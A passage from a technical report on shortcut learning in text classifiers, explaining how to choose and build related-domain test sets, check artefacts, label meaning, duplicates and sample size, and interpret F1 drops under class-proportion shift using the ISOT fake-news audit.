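In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) got a more extreme result with a linear model and 1,000 training examples. One input was the intended feature, which was always right. Another was a shortcut that, as in Li's example, was right for 90% of the training examples. Its values were ten times as large as the intended feature's. The other 298 inputs were random noise. The model classified all the training examples correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples, where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time.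 It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and the noise to memorise the exceptions. A text classifier with thousands of words as inputs is more like this model than Li's, so a developer should not assume that a reliable intended feature will keep a shortcut from causing errors.

### Limits of the model

Li's features are binary, and each is equally reliable for both classes. Words in a text lack this symmetry. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the newsgroup training messages, nearly all of them about atheism, and its absence is much weaker evidence of the class than its presence. If the classes were equally large, a rule that predicted "atheism" for messages with the word and "Christianity" for the rest would be right about 72% of the time, but almost all its mistakes would be on atheism messages. Li's model also assumes that the classes are always equally large, so it has no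 label shift.

With two features, the shortcut rule's lead is (ρ − γ)/2 even if the features are not independent given the label. They may tend to be wrong on the same messages, but only the messages on which they disagree affect the lead. Dependence becomes important when there are many features. For example, "NNTP", "Posting" and "Host" come from the same header line, so they amount to one piece of evidence, but a classifier can give each of them a weight. Splitting a large weight into three smaller ones makes the ridge penalty smaller than it would be for a single word with the same correlation.

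How easily a model can pick up a feature matters even more in neural networks. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues created data in which the intended feature alone would classify 90% of examples correctly and the shortcut alone 85%, but made the shortcut's signal 64 times as strong. Neural networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and this bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models were relatively unbiased. A shortcut can therefore dominate in a neural network even when ρ does not exceed γ.

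A linear score also cannot represent an intended feature that consists of a combination of inputs. In a review, "good" is favourable and "not good" is unfavourable, so neither word alone determines whether the review is favourable. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network trained to predict a label that depends on whether two inputs are equal or different, while a third input serves as a shortcut. Although the combination predicts the label perfectly, the network learns the shortcut first, which hinders its learning of the combination. When exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the trained network misclassifies nearly all of them, even with enough data to learn the combination if there were no shortcut. Simulations suggest that with more exceptions, the network eventually learns the combination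 too, but retains the shortcut.

These results change the conditions under which training produces a shortcut, but they have less effect on the part of the model that describes testing. Once a classifier's answers follow a shortcut, its transfer score depends on how often the shortcut is right in the new domain, regardless of how the classifier came to use it.

### What the test domain must change and what it must keep

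A related-domain test set can show whether a classifier uses a suspected shortcut if the shortcut no longer predicts the label there but the intended feature still does. In the model, ρ<sub>test</sub> should be close to zero or negative, and γ should be about the same as in training. A classifier that uses the shortcut will pass if ρ stays high, and one that doesn't may fail if γ falls.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays partly by recognizing the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Scans of treated patients from a second hospital would also contain the tubes, so ρ would stay high. Scans taken before treatment would not contain them, but if those scans also came from a much less sensitive machine, the signs of a collapsed lung would be harder to see and γ would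 fall.

Testing on unfamiliar data is therefore not enough to reveal a shortcut, and public benchmarks often fail to do so. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift can expose reliance on a spurious correlation. A companion paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states the main condition in words, which is that the correlation must reverse or become sufficiently weak outside the training domain. Where the conditions hold, classifiers with higher in-domain accuracy should not consistently have higher transfer accuracy, but they did on most of the benchmarks that Salaudeen and colleagues examined. The same pattern appears in the two-feature model, where the shortcut rule beats the intended rule both in training and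 at ρ = 0.70. The intended rule does better only once ρ drops below 0.55.

That check needs scores from many classifiers. A developer with only one has to estimate ρ and γ from what they know about how the two datasets were collected. Even if the datasets come from different sources, ρ may not be low. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) reports that question-answering datasets can share shortcuts. The religion web pages have no Usenet headers, so ρ for a header word is about zero, but how well the vocabulary of belief and unbelief separates those pages is much less certain.

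## Choosing and building the related-domain test set

Before running the classifier in a new domain, a developer can check how well a suspected shortcut predicts the labels there. The developer wants a test set where the intended feature still predicts the label but the shortcut no longer does. Checking this takes labelled examples from both domains and some careful reading.

### Where the examples can come from

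Developers have four main options, which tend to break different shortcuts.

| Source of the examples | What changes | Shortcuts likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| A later period of the same source | Events, names, some vocabulary | Formatting and habits of the platform |
| A topic or outlet held out of training | Subject matter or authors | Anything the collection procedure added everywhere |
| A different corpus | Nearly everything, often including the exact meaning of the label | Shortcuts that both corpora happen to share |
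| A purpose-built set | One known shortcut | All the others |

A test set from a later period or a held-out topic is easy to obtain and uses the same label definition. It also tends to keep the artefacts in the training data, as the date-based split of 20 Newsgroups did with the header lines. A test set from a different corpus differs more from the training data, so it can expose shortcuts the developer never suspected. But its labels may mean something slightly different, and it may share a shortcut with the training data, as some question-answering datasets do.

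Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, tested nine existing classifiers on 12 collections of American political texts. One classifier had been trained on short statements that GPT-4 wrote to express liberal or conservative views. Its F1 was 99% on that collection, 81% on a second collection of GPT-4 statements, and between 43% and 58% on the ten collections from other sources, where guessing would get about 50%. A developer who tested it only on the second GPT-4 collection would have thought it transferred well. GPT-4's writing style may have served as a shortcut, but the statements are also easier to classify than most political text. A classifier trained on politicians' tweets got 73% on the second GPT-4 collection, more than on nearly all the collections not written by GPT-4.

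The developer of a purpose-built test set decides which correlation to break. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) uses generated pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own background in training. In one version, 97% of the bulldogs in one training set and 87% in another were in a jungle, while most of the corgis were in a desert. In the test pictures, all the corgis were in the jungle, and every other breed was also shown against a background associated with a different breed in training. A classifier that relied only on the background would get 0% accuracy. An ordinary network got about 66%, so it had learned a good deal about dogs but still relied partly on the background.

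The equivalent for newsgroups would be to swap the headers of held-out messages between the classes. The rest of each message stays the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from the headers. But this test would not detect reliance on the names in quoted passages, or on any other shortcut the developer has not thought to swap.

### Why a new domain need not break a shortcut

Many public benchmarks test classifiers on a new domain without changing any particular shortcut. Lynch and colleagues put WILDS, NICO and MetaShift in this group. In one part of WILDS, the test images are several years newer than the training images, but the benchmark doesn't deliberately reverse the correlations in the training images. It measures how well a classifier handles changes over time. If one type of building is common in a region in both periods, a classifier can still use the region to predict the building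 type.

Salaudeen and colleagues, who examined this problem across benchmarks, suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the circumstances in which people collect data. For a text classifier, a discussion site that changes its software could serve the same purpose, because the old header lines would disappear at once while the same people continued the same arguments.

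Part of a benchmark can also be more useful than the whole. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for subsets on which classifiers with higher in-domain accuracy did worse. Some of the subsets they found contained more than half of the test set, even though classifiers with higher in-domain accuracy did better on the test set as a whole. The examples in these subsets had something in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although a search for exceptions will usually find a few. If a candidate set combines forums, blogs and church websites, recording where each page came from and checking each type separately is therefore worthwhile.

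### The selection checklist

| Check | How to do it | Reason to repair or reject the set |
|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | Count them in each class; train a classifier on them alone | They still predict the label |
| Meaning of the label | Have people relabel a sample without seeing the labels | Their answers often differ from the labels |
| Sources | List the types of site, author and period for each class | The classes come from different types of source |
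| Format and overlap | Align codes, length and preprocessing; search for duplicates | The same text occurs in both domains |
| Size | Calculate the margin of error | The margin is too wide to settle the question |
| Independence | Record every use of the set | Its scores have influenced the classifier |
| Pretraining | Test new pages and the model before fine-tuning | The model may already know the pages |

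### Checking the artefacts

The list of suspected shortcuts should start with any odd words in explanations of the classifier's predictions, then add anything the collection procedure could have introduced, such as headers, signatures and quotation marks. The possible shortcuts depend on the exact version of the data. In *Standardness Clouds Meaning*, Cech, Wegen and colleagues (2024) list three versions of 20 Newsgroups, which keep different headers and different numbers of duplicates. They also found that 3% of the authors wrote about a third of the lines, so the names and habits of a few people are obvious candidates.

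The next step is to count how many documents in each class contain each artefact. If the classes are the same size, and a share *a* of one class and *b* of the other contain it, the best rule that uses only this artefact has an accuracy of

1/2 + |*a* − *b*|/2

For "Posting" in the newsgroup training messages, *a* is about 43.6% and *b* is about 0.4%, so the rule's accuracy is 71.6%. If the word occurred in 3% of 819 atheist web pages and 2% of 819 Christian ones, the rule's accuracy on those pages would be 50.5%. The one-point difference between the classes would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so there may be no link between the word and the class on those pages.

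Words need to be counted separately in each class. A word that occurs in a fifth of the new pages is harmless if it is equally common in both classes, but if nearly all those pages belong to the class it indicated in training, the set is useless for testing that shortcut.

To check whether length still predicts the class, the developer can find the length cutoff that best separates the classes in the training data and apply it to the new documents. If the test set is meant to expose this shortcut, the cutoff should do no better than chance. On Haroon's second Urdu collection, a cutoff from the first collection would do no better than chance because the fake and real articles are equally long.

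Several weak artefacts can add up to a strong shortcut. To measure their combined effect, the developer trains a second classifier on the original data using only the artefacts, such as headers, names, punctuation and length, and scores it on the candidate set. If it gets 85% in-domain but 51% on the candidate set, these shortcuts don't work on that set. If it gets 75% on the candidate set, the original classifier could pass the test by using the same artefacts.

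The same method can roughly check whether the intended feature still predicts the label in the new domain. Someone who has not seen the new pages writes a list of words related to the label, such as "God", "faith" and "atheist", and the developer trains a classifier on those words alone. If its accuracy falls sharply on the new pages, a classifier that uses no shortcut might also fail there.

### Checking what the label means

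A text's newsgroup, its subject and the belief it expresses are three different labels. A church's page on how to answer atheists is about atheism, but its author is a Christian.

Many messages in a newsgroup are not about its subject. Cech and colleagues read the first 100 messages in the atheism group's file and judged that only 26 were about atheism. One of the others was part of an argument about the causes of depression and made sense only to someone who had read the rest of the thread. The sample was not random and the standard was strict, so 26% is a poor estimate for the whole group. Still, the result shows that a classifier could learn the newsgroup label well without learning to recognise texts about atheism.

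Volf and Simko's 12 collections have a similar problem. In some, "left" describes the news outlet that published an article. In others, it describes the party of a tweet's author or the view GPT-4 was supposed to express. Labeling articles by their outlet sometimes does little harm. An earlier study they cite found that labels for individual articles differed from those for their outlets in only 3.11% of cases.

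Volf and Simko also tested classifiers that decide whether a text is about politics. The best one did well on every collection except a set of news articles, where its accuracy was 33%. They had labelled all these articles as political because the collection was made for studying political leaning. When they read the articles that the classifier had called non-political, they found that most of them really were, so the low score came mostly from wrong labels. They then used the same classifier to filter out the non-political articles, which was reasonable for preparing training data. Filtering a test set with the classifier being tested would hide some of its errors, because it would remove any political articles that the classifier had wrongly called non-political.

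To find such problems in advance, the developer can draw a random sample from each domain, remove the known artefacts, mix the texts and ask several people to label them without seeing the original labels. They should all answer the same written question, with "can't tell" as an option. *Digital Guardians* (2025) describes such a check on reader comments from German newspapers, which the original annotators had labelled as hate speech or not. Four people relabelled 91 comments. They agreed with one another on 51, and in five cases all four thought the original label was wrong. Each person found between 18 and 45 comments that lacked the context needed to judge them.

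From this, the study projects 78 to 96 wrong labels in the full test set of 1,592, with 90% confidence. That range is much too narrow for a sample of 91. A standard 90% interval for five errors in 91 comments is about 3% to 11%, or roughly 40 to 170 wrong labels in the full set.

Even a modest error rate affects the transfer gap. If 5.5% of the labels in a two-class set are wrong at random, a classifier that is really right 90% of the time will score

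0.90 × 0.945 + 0.10 × 0.055 = 85.6%

The other 4.4 points will look like a failure to transfer if the in-domain labels are clean.

### Collecting both classes from the same types of source

A new test set can also contain a shortcut. Suppose the atheist pages come mostly from discussion forums and the Christian pages from church websites. Forum pages contain words such as "posting" and "Re:", so the newsgroup shortcut would work again. A reference classifier trained on these pages would also get an inflated score by learning to tell forums from church websites.

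For example, most of the 18 collections that Volf and Simko assembled for recognising political texts contain no political texts. The non-political texts include recipes, film reviews and everyday dialogues, while many of the political ones are news articles. Volf and Simko combined samples into a test set with almost equal numbers of political and non-political texts. This balance makes accuracy easier to interpret, but a classifier could still do well by separating news from recipes.

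To fix this, the developer looks for a Christian forum of about the same age and size as each atheist forum, and matches blogs and organisations' websites in the same way. The same program should download all the pages and extract their text. The developer can then train an artefact-only classifier on part of the new set and test it on pages from other sites in the set to check whether any difference in format remains.

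### Aligning the two datasets and removing duplicates

Datasets on the same subject often use different labels, and the rules for converting them can change what a label means. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) converts two hate-speech datasets, Davidson and HateXplain, to the labels "hate" and "not hate". In Davidson, a tweet counts as hate if most annotators chose "hate", or if most chose "offensive" and at least one chose "hate". The second group makes up 69.8% of the hate class. The HateXplain conversion leaves out every post that most annotators called offensive, so it would exclude that whole group. A classifier's score could drop from one dataset to the other for this reason alone, so a developer who wants to measure transfer should apply one rule to both.

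The new documents must go through the same preprocessing as the training data. Many classifiers process only the beginning of a text, and Volf and Simko's stop after 256 tokens (roughly 256 words). If a web page starts with 200 words of menus and cookie notices, such a classifier receives almost none of the page's main text. The developer should remove this text from both classes and set a minimum document length before looking at any scores.

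Duplicates across the two domains make transfer look better than it is. In *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification*, Canoski, Spasev and colleagues (2026) trained a network on PlantVillage, a collection of leaf photographs, and tested it on other collections with the same four classes. It scored 100% on New Plant Diseases, which contains every grape picture in PlantVillage. On photographs taken independently in vineyards, it scored 16.7%, which is worse than random guessing.

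Exact copies explained only part of the high accuracy. The same network got 99.75% on a third collection, PDR2018, that shared only 89 identical images with PlantVillage. The published accuracies imply that PDR2018's test set has about 400 images, so less than a quarter of them could be exact copies. The rest may include resized copies, which the search for identical pixels would have missed, or pictures taken under very similar conditions.

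To find duplicate texts, Volf and Simko kept only the letters, converted them to lower case, and searched each text for 50 characters from the middle of another. They chose the middle because programs that download web pages often differ in what they include at the beginning and end. Two of their news collections had 5,132 matches, equal to 80.2% of one and 66.5% of the other. Some matches are false, for example when two articles quote the same politician, so someone should read a sample of them.

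Duplicates between the original collection's training and test data can also exaggerate the transfer gap by raising the in-domain score, even if the related-domain set is perfect. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) finds that 35.2% of the test documents in a standard collection of scanned documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. The figure is 82% for specifications, because organisations reuse their templates, and 7% for emails.

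### Calculating the size

To estimate an accuracy of about *p* to within *d* either way, with 95% confidence, a developer needs

*n* = 1.96² *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

independent examples. Someone with no idea what accuracy to expect should use 50%, which gives the largest number.

| Expected accuracy | Within 5 points | Within 3 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 1,068 | 2,401 |
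| 70% | 323 | 897 | 2,017 |
| 90% | 139 | 385 | 865 |

The transfer gap needs more, because the in-domain score is uncertain as well. Take a classifier that gets 94% on 717 held-out newsgroup messages and probably about 70% on web pages. To know the gap to within 3 points, the developer solves

1.96 √(0.94 × 0.06/717 + 0.70 × 0.30/*n*) = 0.03

which gives *n* = 1,350. No number of web pages could bring the margin below 1.7 points, since that much comes from the newsgroup messages.

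Pages from the same website are not independent. If each site contributes *m* pages, and *r* is the correlation between the classifier's successes on two pages from one site, the required number of pages is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With *r* = 0.1 and 20 pages per site, this factor is 2.9, which raises the requirement from 1,350 pages to about 3,900. With five pages per site, the factor is 1.4, and about 1,900 pages are enough. Adding sites is therefore usually a better use of time than adding pages from the same sites.

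Recall for a class is measured only on examples of that class, and measuring it to within 5 percentage points can take 385 of them. If only 5% of documents belong to the rarer class, a random sample would need about 7,700 documents to include that many, so collecting each class separately takes less work. The class proportions in the test set will then differ from those in actual use.

### Keeping the set out of tuning

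A test set becomes less useful when developers use its scores to choose or change the classifier. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a classifier, each correct on 70% of all pages in the new domain. On a sample of 1,000 pages, their scores will vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. If the versions err independently, the highest-scoring one will score about 72.7% on average, although it is no better than the others. Real versions of one classifier share many errors, so the inflation would be smaller.

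Hiding the pages and revealing only the scores does not prevent this. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains that the usual margins of error assume that the model was chosen independently of the test set, which is not true of a model chosen by its scores on that set.

In practice, reuse has damaged ordinary benchmarks less than this theory might suggest. The same paper cites an analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting to the test sets. When researchers built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, accuracy fell by 3–15% on one and 11–14% on the other. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this drop to differences between the old and new images.

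That evidence is less reassuring for a related-domain test. Versions with the same in-domain score can differ greatly in how well they transfer, so choosing by transfer score can change the result by much more than sampling noise. The chosen version may be better on these web pages, but its score no longer predicts how it will do on a source that had no part in the choice. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) cites such a case from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). Several methods had seemed to stop classifiers from relying on the colour of handwritten digits, but most of the improvement vanished when researchers could no longer use the test domain to choose the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that such a method is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing the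 model.

One solution is to use a third domain only for tuning. In an experiment with hospital records, Zhang and colleagues added an artificial shortcut, a copy of the label with some values flipped. In one setting, they flipped 10% of the values on average in the training hospitals, 50% in the tuning domain and 90% in the test domain. In the two-feature model, these rates correspond to correlations of 0.8, 0 and −0.8 between the shortcut and the label. Researchers could therefore detect reliance on the shortcut in the tuning domain and keep the test domain for the final evaluation.

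Volf and Simko, by contrast, trained on all but one of their collections and used examples from the remaining one to choose when to stop training. Their scores on that collection are therefore not transfer scores as defined here and are probably somewhat too high.

Developers overfit to a test set faster when they read the classifier's mistakes than when they see only its score, because each mistake suggests a specific change. A developer who expects to investigate a low score should split the set by website in advance, read mistakes from only one part, and keep the other for a final test. Each part must be large enough for its purpose.

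### Classifiers that may have met the pages in pretraining

Many text classifiers are now language models pretrained on a huge amount of web text and then fine-tuned on labelled examples. Pretraining can include a website that is absent from the labelled data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of an unseen test domain does not deal with pretraining. The religion web pages came from public sites and have been available as a file for years, so a recent model may well have been pretrained on them.

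Familiarity with the test text can affect a model's score even if the model never saw the labels. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *DCR*, continued the pretraining of a small language model on text from SST-2, a public collection of favourable and unfavourable sentences from film reviews. The model's accuracy rose from 29.2% to 94.6% when they included the sentences without labels, and to 94.9% with labels. Related text that did not mention the collection raised it only to 39.2%. But 29.2% is far below chance on a two-class task, so the original model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Some of the improvement may have come from learning how to respond rather than from remembering the sentences.

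Xu and colleagues also questioned existing models about the collections and combined the answers into a contamination score from 0 to 100%. Qwen2.5-7B, a widely used model whose training data are secret, scored 67.6% for SST-2. The larger Qwen2.5 models scored about 55–58% for LIAR2, a fake-news collection released only in 2024. A model trained on filtered public data scored zero for both. These scores are indirect evidence, since they depend on which questions were asked and how people judged the answers.

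Classification from tables has the same problem. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reports that language models have memorised some of the best-known public tables. It found only one paper on such models that explicitly investigated contamination.

If the pretraining data are public, a developer can search them for test items. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a common method, which flags each test item that shares 13 consecutive words with the pretraining data and recalculates the score without the flagged items. For models with secret training data, *BenchMarker* (2026) searches the web instead, and assumes that anything online is probably in some model's training data. This works for exam questions but not for a test set made of web pages, which are all online.

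If the model may have seen the test pages during pretraining, it is better to collect pages published after its training data end. A lower score on the new pages could mean that the model had memorised the old ones, but it could also mean that the subject has changed. A simple word-based classifier without pretraining can serve as a control. If both classifiers lose five points on the new pages, those pages are probably just harder. If the language model loses 15 points and the control loses five, earlier exposure is a plausible reason for the difference.

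A developer should also measure a zero-shot baseline, the pretrained model's score when it gets only a description of the task and no labelled examples. Suppose this baseline is 88% on the religion web pages. If the model still scores 88% after fine-tuning on newsgroup messages, that score is little evidence of what it learned from those messages. If its score drops to 65%, the model has learned during fine-tuning to use something other than the information that had been enough to classify the pages.

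## Running the test and separating lost discrimination from changed class proportions

If F1 is lower on the related-domain test set than on the in-domain one, the classifier may be worse at telling the classes apart in the new domain. But F1 also falls when the class it measures becomes rarer, and when the new documents are hard for any classifier, so the developer can't identify the cause from the two F1 scores alone.

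### The run

The developer first freezes the classifier's weights and everything else that affects a prediction, including the text cleaning, the vocabulary and the decision threshold. The developer has to choose the threshold using the original data, because someone who had seen the related-domain labels could pick the threshold that scored best on them. When Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, applied five rules for choosing a threshold to the same simulated classifier, its F1 on the test data ranged from 0.515 to 0.738.

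The same program then scores both test sets and saves every document's label, numerical score, predicted class and website to a file. From this file, the developer can calculate all the metrics and run paired significance tests between classifiers. To check the program, the developer can shuffle the training labels and run everything again. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, did this and got a ROC-AUC of 0.497. A result well above 0.5 would have meant that the correct labels were leaking into the input.

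For each test set, the developer should report:

- the number of documents in each class
- recall and the false-positive rate, which is the share of the other class that the classifier wrongly flags
- balanced accuracy, ROC-AUC and F1, with intervals
- the same scores for a program that always gives the same answer
- on the related domain, the score of a reference classifier

The simple margin of error from earlier sections fails for rates near 0% or 100%. If a classifier gets 100 out of 100 documents right, that formula gives a margin of zero. Baygin and colleagues use the Wilson interval instead. For a rate *p* measured on *n* documents, with *z* = 1.96, its limits are

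(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 100 out of 100, this gives 96.3% to 100%.

F1 is not a simple proportion, so the developer needs a bootstrap to calculate its confidence interval. The developer draws documents from the test set at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original set, and then calculates F1. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the F1 values form the interval. If each website contributed many pages, the developer should draw whole websites rather than individual pages. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, 700 recordings came from only ten people. The classifier got most of the recordings right for seven of the ten people, and the interval for that 70% runs from 35% to 93%.

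### The reference classifier

A transfer gap is the difference between scores on two sets of documents, one of which may be harder. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a classifier that scores 90 in its own domain and 75 in each of two others. A reference classifier trained and tested within each new domain scores 80 in one and 70 in the other.

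| | In-domain score | Transfer score | Reference score | Transfer gap | Reference minus transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First new domain | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| Second new domain | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 |

The transfer gap is 15 points both times. In the second domain, however, the transferred classifier does better than one trained there, so it would be odd to blame its score on shortcuts. In general,

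transfer gap = (reference − transfer) + (in-domain − reference)

The first bracket is what the classifier loses by having learned elsewhere, and the second is the difference in difficulty between the domains.

Calderon and colleagues measured both bracketed terms over more than 14,000 shifts between domains. For fine-tuned models, the difference in difficulty accounted for at least 75% of the variation in the transfer gap on five of seven tasks. Some of this association is expected because the gap includes that difference. On sentiment analysis, the task most like the examples in this report, the difference accounted for only 34% of the variation, so the gap there depended much more on how well the models transferred.

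Medical researchers use the same comparison. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes refitting a model on the new patients to get a benchmark for its ROC-AUC. *Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Rectal Cancer* (2026) evaluates a published model that predicts whether a tumour will disappear after treatment. The model had a ROC-AUC of 0.78 in its own external validation, but 0.62 on 348 patients elsewhere. Refitting the same six predictors to the new patients gave only 0.63, or 0.60 after correcting for overfitting. The ROC-AUC was therefore low because the six predictors carried little information about these patients, not because the published weights were wrong for them.

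Ideally, the reference classifier has the same design and number of training documents as the original. *WILDS* (2020) notes that this is rarely possible, because most of the labelled data usually come from the original domain. Its alternative is to replace some of the original training documents with documents from the new domain, keep the total about the same, and test on the rest of the new domain. The result may be slightly too low, because the classifier has to fit both domains at once. If the related-domain set is small, a developer can also divide its websites into five groups, train on four, test on the fifth, and rotate.

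The reference score may still be higher than a classifier could achieve using only the intended features, as it probably was for Chan's decision tree on the religion web pages.

### The ISOT corpus and its subject field

Verma's audit shows how much these extra numbers matter. It examines a collection of 44,898 news articles that researchers often use to train fake-news classifiers, with reported accuracies above 99%. The ISOT research lab at the University of Victoria compiled the collection, taking the real articles from legitimate news sites and the fake ones from sites that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had flagged as unreliable. Nearly all the 21,417 real articles come from the news agency Reuters. The labels are therefore based on who published each article, and nobody checked whether the individual articles were true.

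Each article also has a subject field. Real articles have the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", while fake ones have one of six others, such as "left-news" or "Middle-east". Verma trained a classifier on this field alone, and it had an F1 of 1.000.

For the other experiments, Verma removed the field and fixed two more problems. The word "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones, and 19.4% of the test articles in a naive split also appeared word for word in the training data. Removing "Reuters" and the duplicates lowered a logistic regression classifier's F1 only from 0.9935 to 0.9814.

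The remaining difference was in style and was spread over many words. The strongest signs of a real article included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports. Signs of a fake one included "video", "featured" and "getty", which came from website captions and picture credits. Verma deleted the 1,000 most heavily weighted words, and F1 was still 0.926. Training on just 543 articles gave an F1 of 0.933. Deleting a list of words, as Ribeiro's crowd workers did with the newsgroup messages, would not remove a shortcut like this.

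### The topic split

Verma split the 38,826 remaining articles into training and test sets three times, once at random, once by date and once by subject. In the subject split, the real articles were about American politics in the training set and world news in the test set. The fake articles covered three subjects in the training set and the other three in the test set.

The main classifier was a linear model. Its inputs were single words and two-word phrases, weighted more heavily if they were frequent in an article but rare in the collection. The recall, precision and F1 below are for the "fake" class.

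| | Random split | Topic split |
|---|---|---|
| Test articles | 7,766 | 11,024 |
| Share of fake articles | 0.461 | 0.119 |
| Recall | 0.9877 | 0.9498 |
| Precision | 0.9933 | 0.7011 |
| F1 | 0.9905 | 0.8067 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9910 | 0.9475 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.9995 | 0.9872 |

F1 fell by 18 points, almost entirely because precision fell. In the topic split, 30% of the articles the classifier flagged as fake were real.

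The columns describe two separately trained classifiers, since each split has its own training data. The topic-split classifier's own in-domain score is its F1 on held-out articles with the training subjects, which was 0.9928, close enough to 0.9905 that the comparison still works. The topic split also differs from a related-domain test as defined here, because the real articles still come from Reuters. A classifier that recognises the agency's style can keep using that style.

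### How class proportions change precision and F1

Let *s* be the share of fake articles, *R* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Out of all the articles, a share *sR* are fake and flagged, and a share (1 − *s*)*f* are real but flagged. Precision is the fake part of everything flagged:

precision = *sR* / (*sR* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

Combining this with recall gives

F1 = 2*sR* / (*sR* + *s* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

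*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) uses an equivalent formula. The share *s* appears in both equations, so precision and F1 can change even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. For example, when Baygin and colleagues keep recall at 0.8 and the false-positive rate at 0.1, precision falls from 0.889 with half the cases positive to 0.008 with one in a thousand positive.

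In the random split, the linear classifier wrongly flagged 24 of 4,186 real articles, or 0.6%. The Wilson interval is 0.4% to 0.9%. For the topic split, the published precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 5.5%, or some 530 of 9,700 real articles. To see what F1 this classifier would have had with the old proportions, we can put *s* = 0.461, *R* = 0.950 and *f* = 0.055 into the formula:

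F1 = 0.876 / (0.438 + 0.461 + 0.030) ≈ 0.94

Verma reached the same figure by prior matching, a resampling procedure that keeps all the fake articles in the test set and draws just enough real ones to make the fake share 0.461 again. Over 20 draws, F1 averaged 0.9427, with a standard deviation of 0.0032. That deviation reflects only the choice of real articles, so it is not a full margin of error. The formula needs no random draws and uses every real article. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes using such a formula to recalculate precision for a fixed reference proportion whenever test sets have different class proportions.

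Verma concludes that most of the 18-point fall comes from the changed proportions and a badly placed threshold. The formula can help check this claim because it also gives the F1 that the random-split classifier would have had if only 11.9% of the articles had been fake.

| F1 | 46.1% fake | 11.9% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and false-positive rate from the random split | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| Recall and false-positive rate from the topic split | 0.943 | 0.807 |

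If we change the classifier's error rates first and the class proportions second, F1 falls by 4.7 points and then by another 13.6. In the opposite order, changing the proportions lowers F1 by 1.7 points and changing the error rates lowers it by 16.6. The order matters because a false-positive rate of 5.5% lowers F1 only slightly when the classes are about equally large, but a lot when there are more than seven real articles for every fake one. Neither order is more correct, so it makes little sense to divide the fall in F1 into two percentages. It is clearer to report that the false-positive rate rose about tenfold and that F1 would be 0.94 at the old proportions.

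### Ranking and the threshold

Balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC do not depend on the class proportions as long as the classifier's scores within each class stay the same. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.9910 to 0.9475, so the average of the two classes' error rates rose from 0.9% to about 5.3%. ROC-AUC fell from 0.9995 to 0.9872, which means that a random real article now scores higher than a random fake one in about one of every 78 pairs, up from one in 2,000. The classifier therefore lost some of its ability to tell the classes apart but kept most of it.

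These two metrics also separate ranking from the threshold. If all the scores in the new domain rose by the same amount, ROC-AUC would stay the same, but the frozen threshold would flag too many articles. Verma tried every threshold on the topic-split scores and found that the best one would have raised F1 from 0.8067 to 0.8887. Nobody could have chosen that threshold in advance, because finding it requires the test labels, but the increase in F1 shows how much of the loss a better threshold could have recovered.

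The split itself probably made the threshold worse. Verma's counts imply that about 60% of the topic-split training articles were fake, compared with 11.9% of the test articles. If only the proportions had changed, a developer could correct for this with a short calculation. Let *s* be the share of fake articles in training and *s*′ the share in the new domain. Then

new odds of fake = old odds × [*s*′/(1 − *s*′)] / [*s*/(1 − *s*)]

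With these shares, the multiplier is about 0.09. An article that a well-calibrated classifier rates as 50% likely to be fake would actually have about an 8% chance of being fake, and the threshold that makes the fewest errors would move from 0.5 to about 0.92. The correction requires knowing *s*′ and assumes pure label shift. A developer who uses it should also report the score with the frozen threshold, which shows how the classifier would have performed without the correction.

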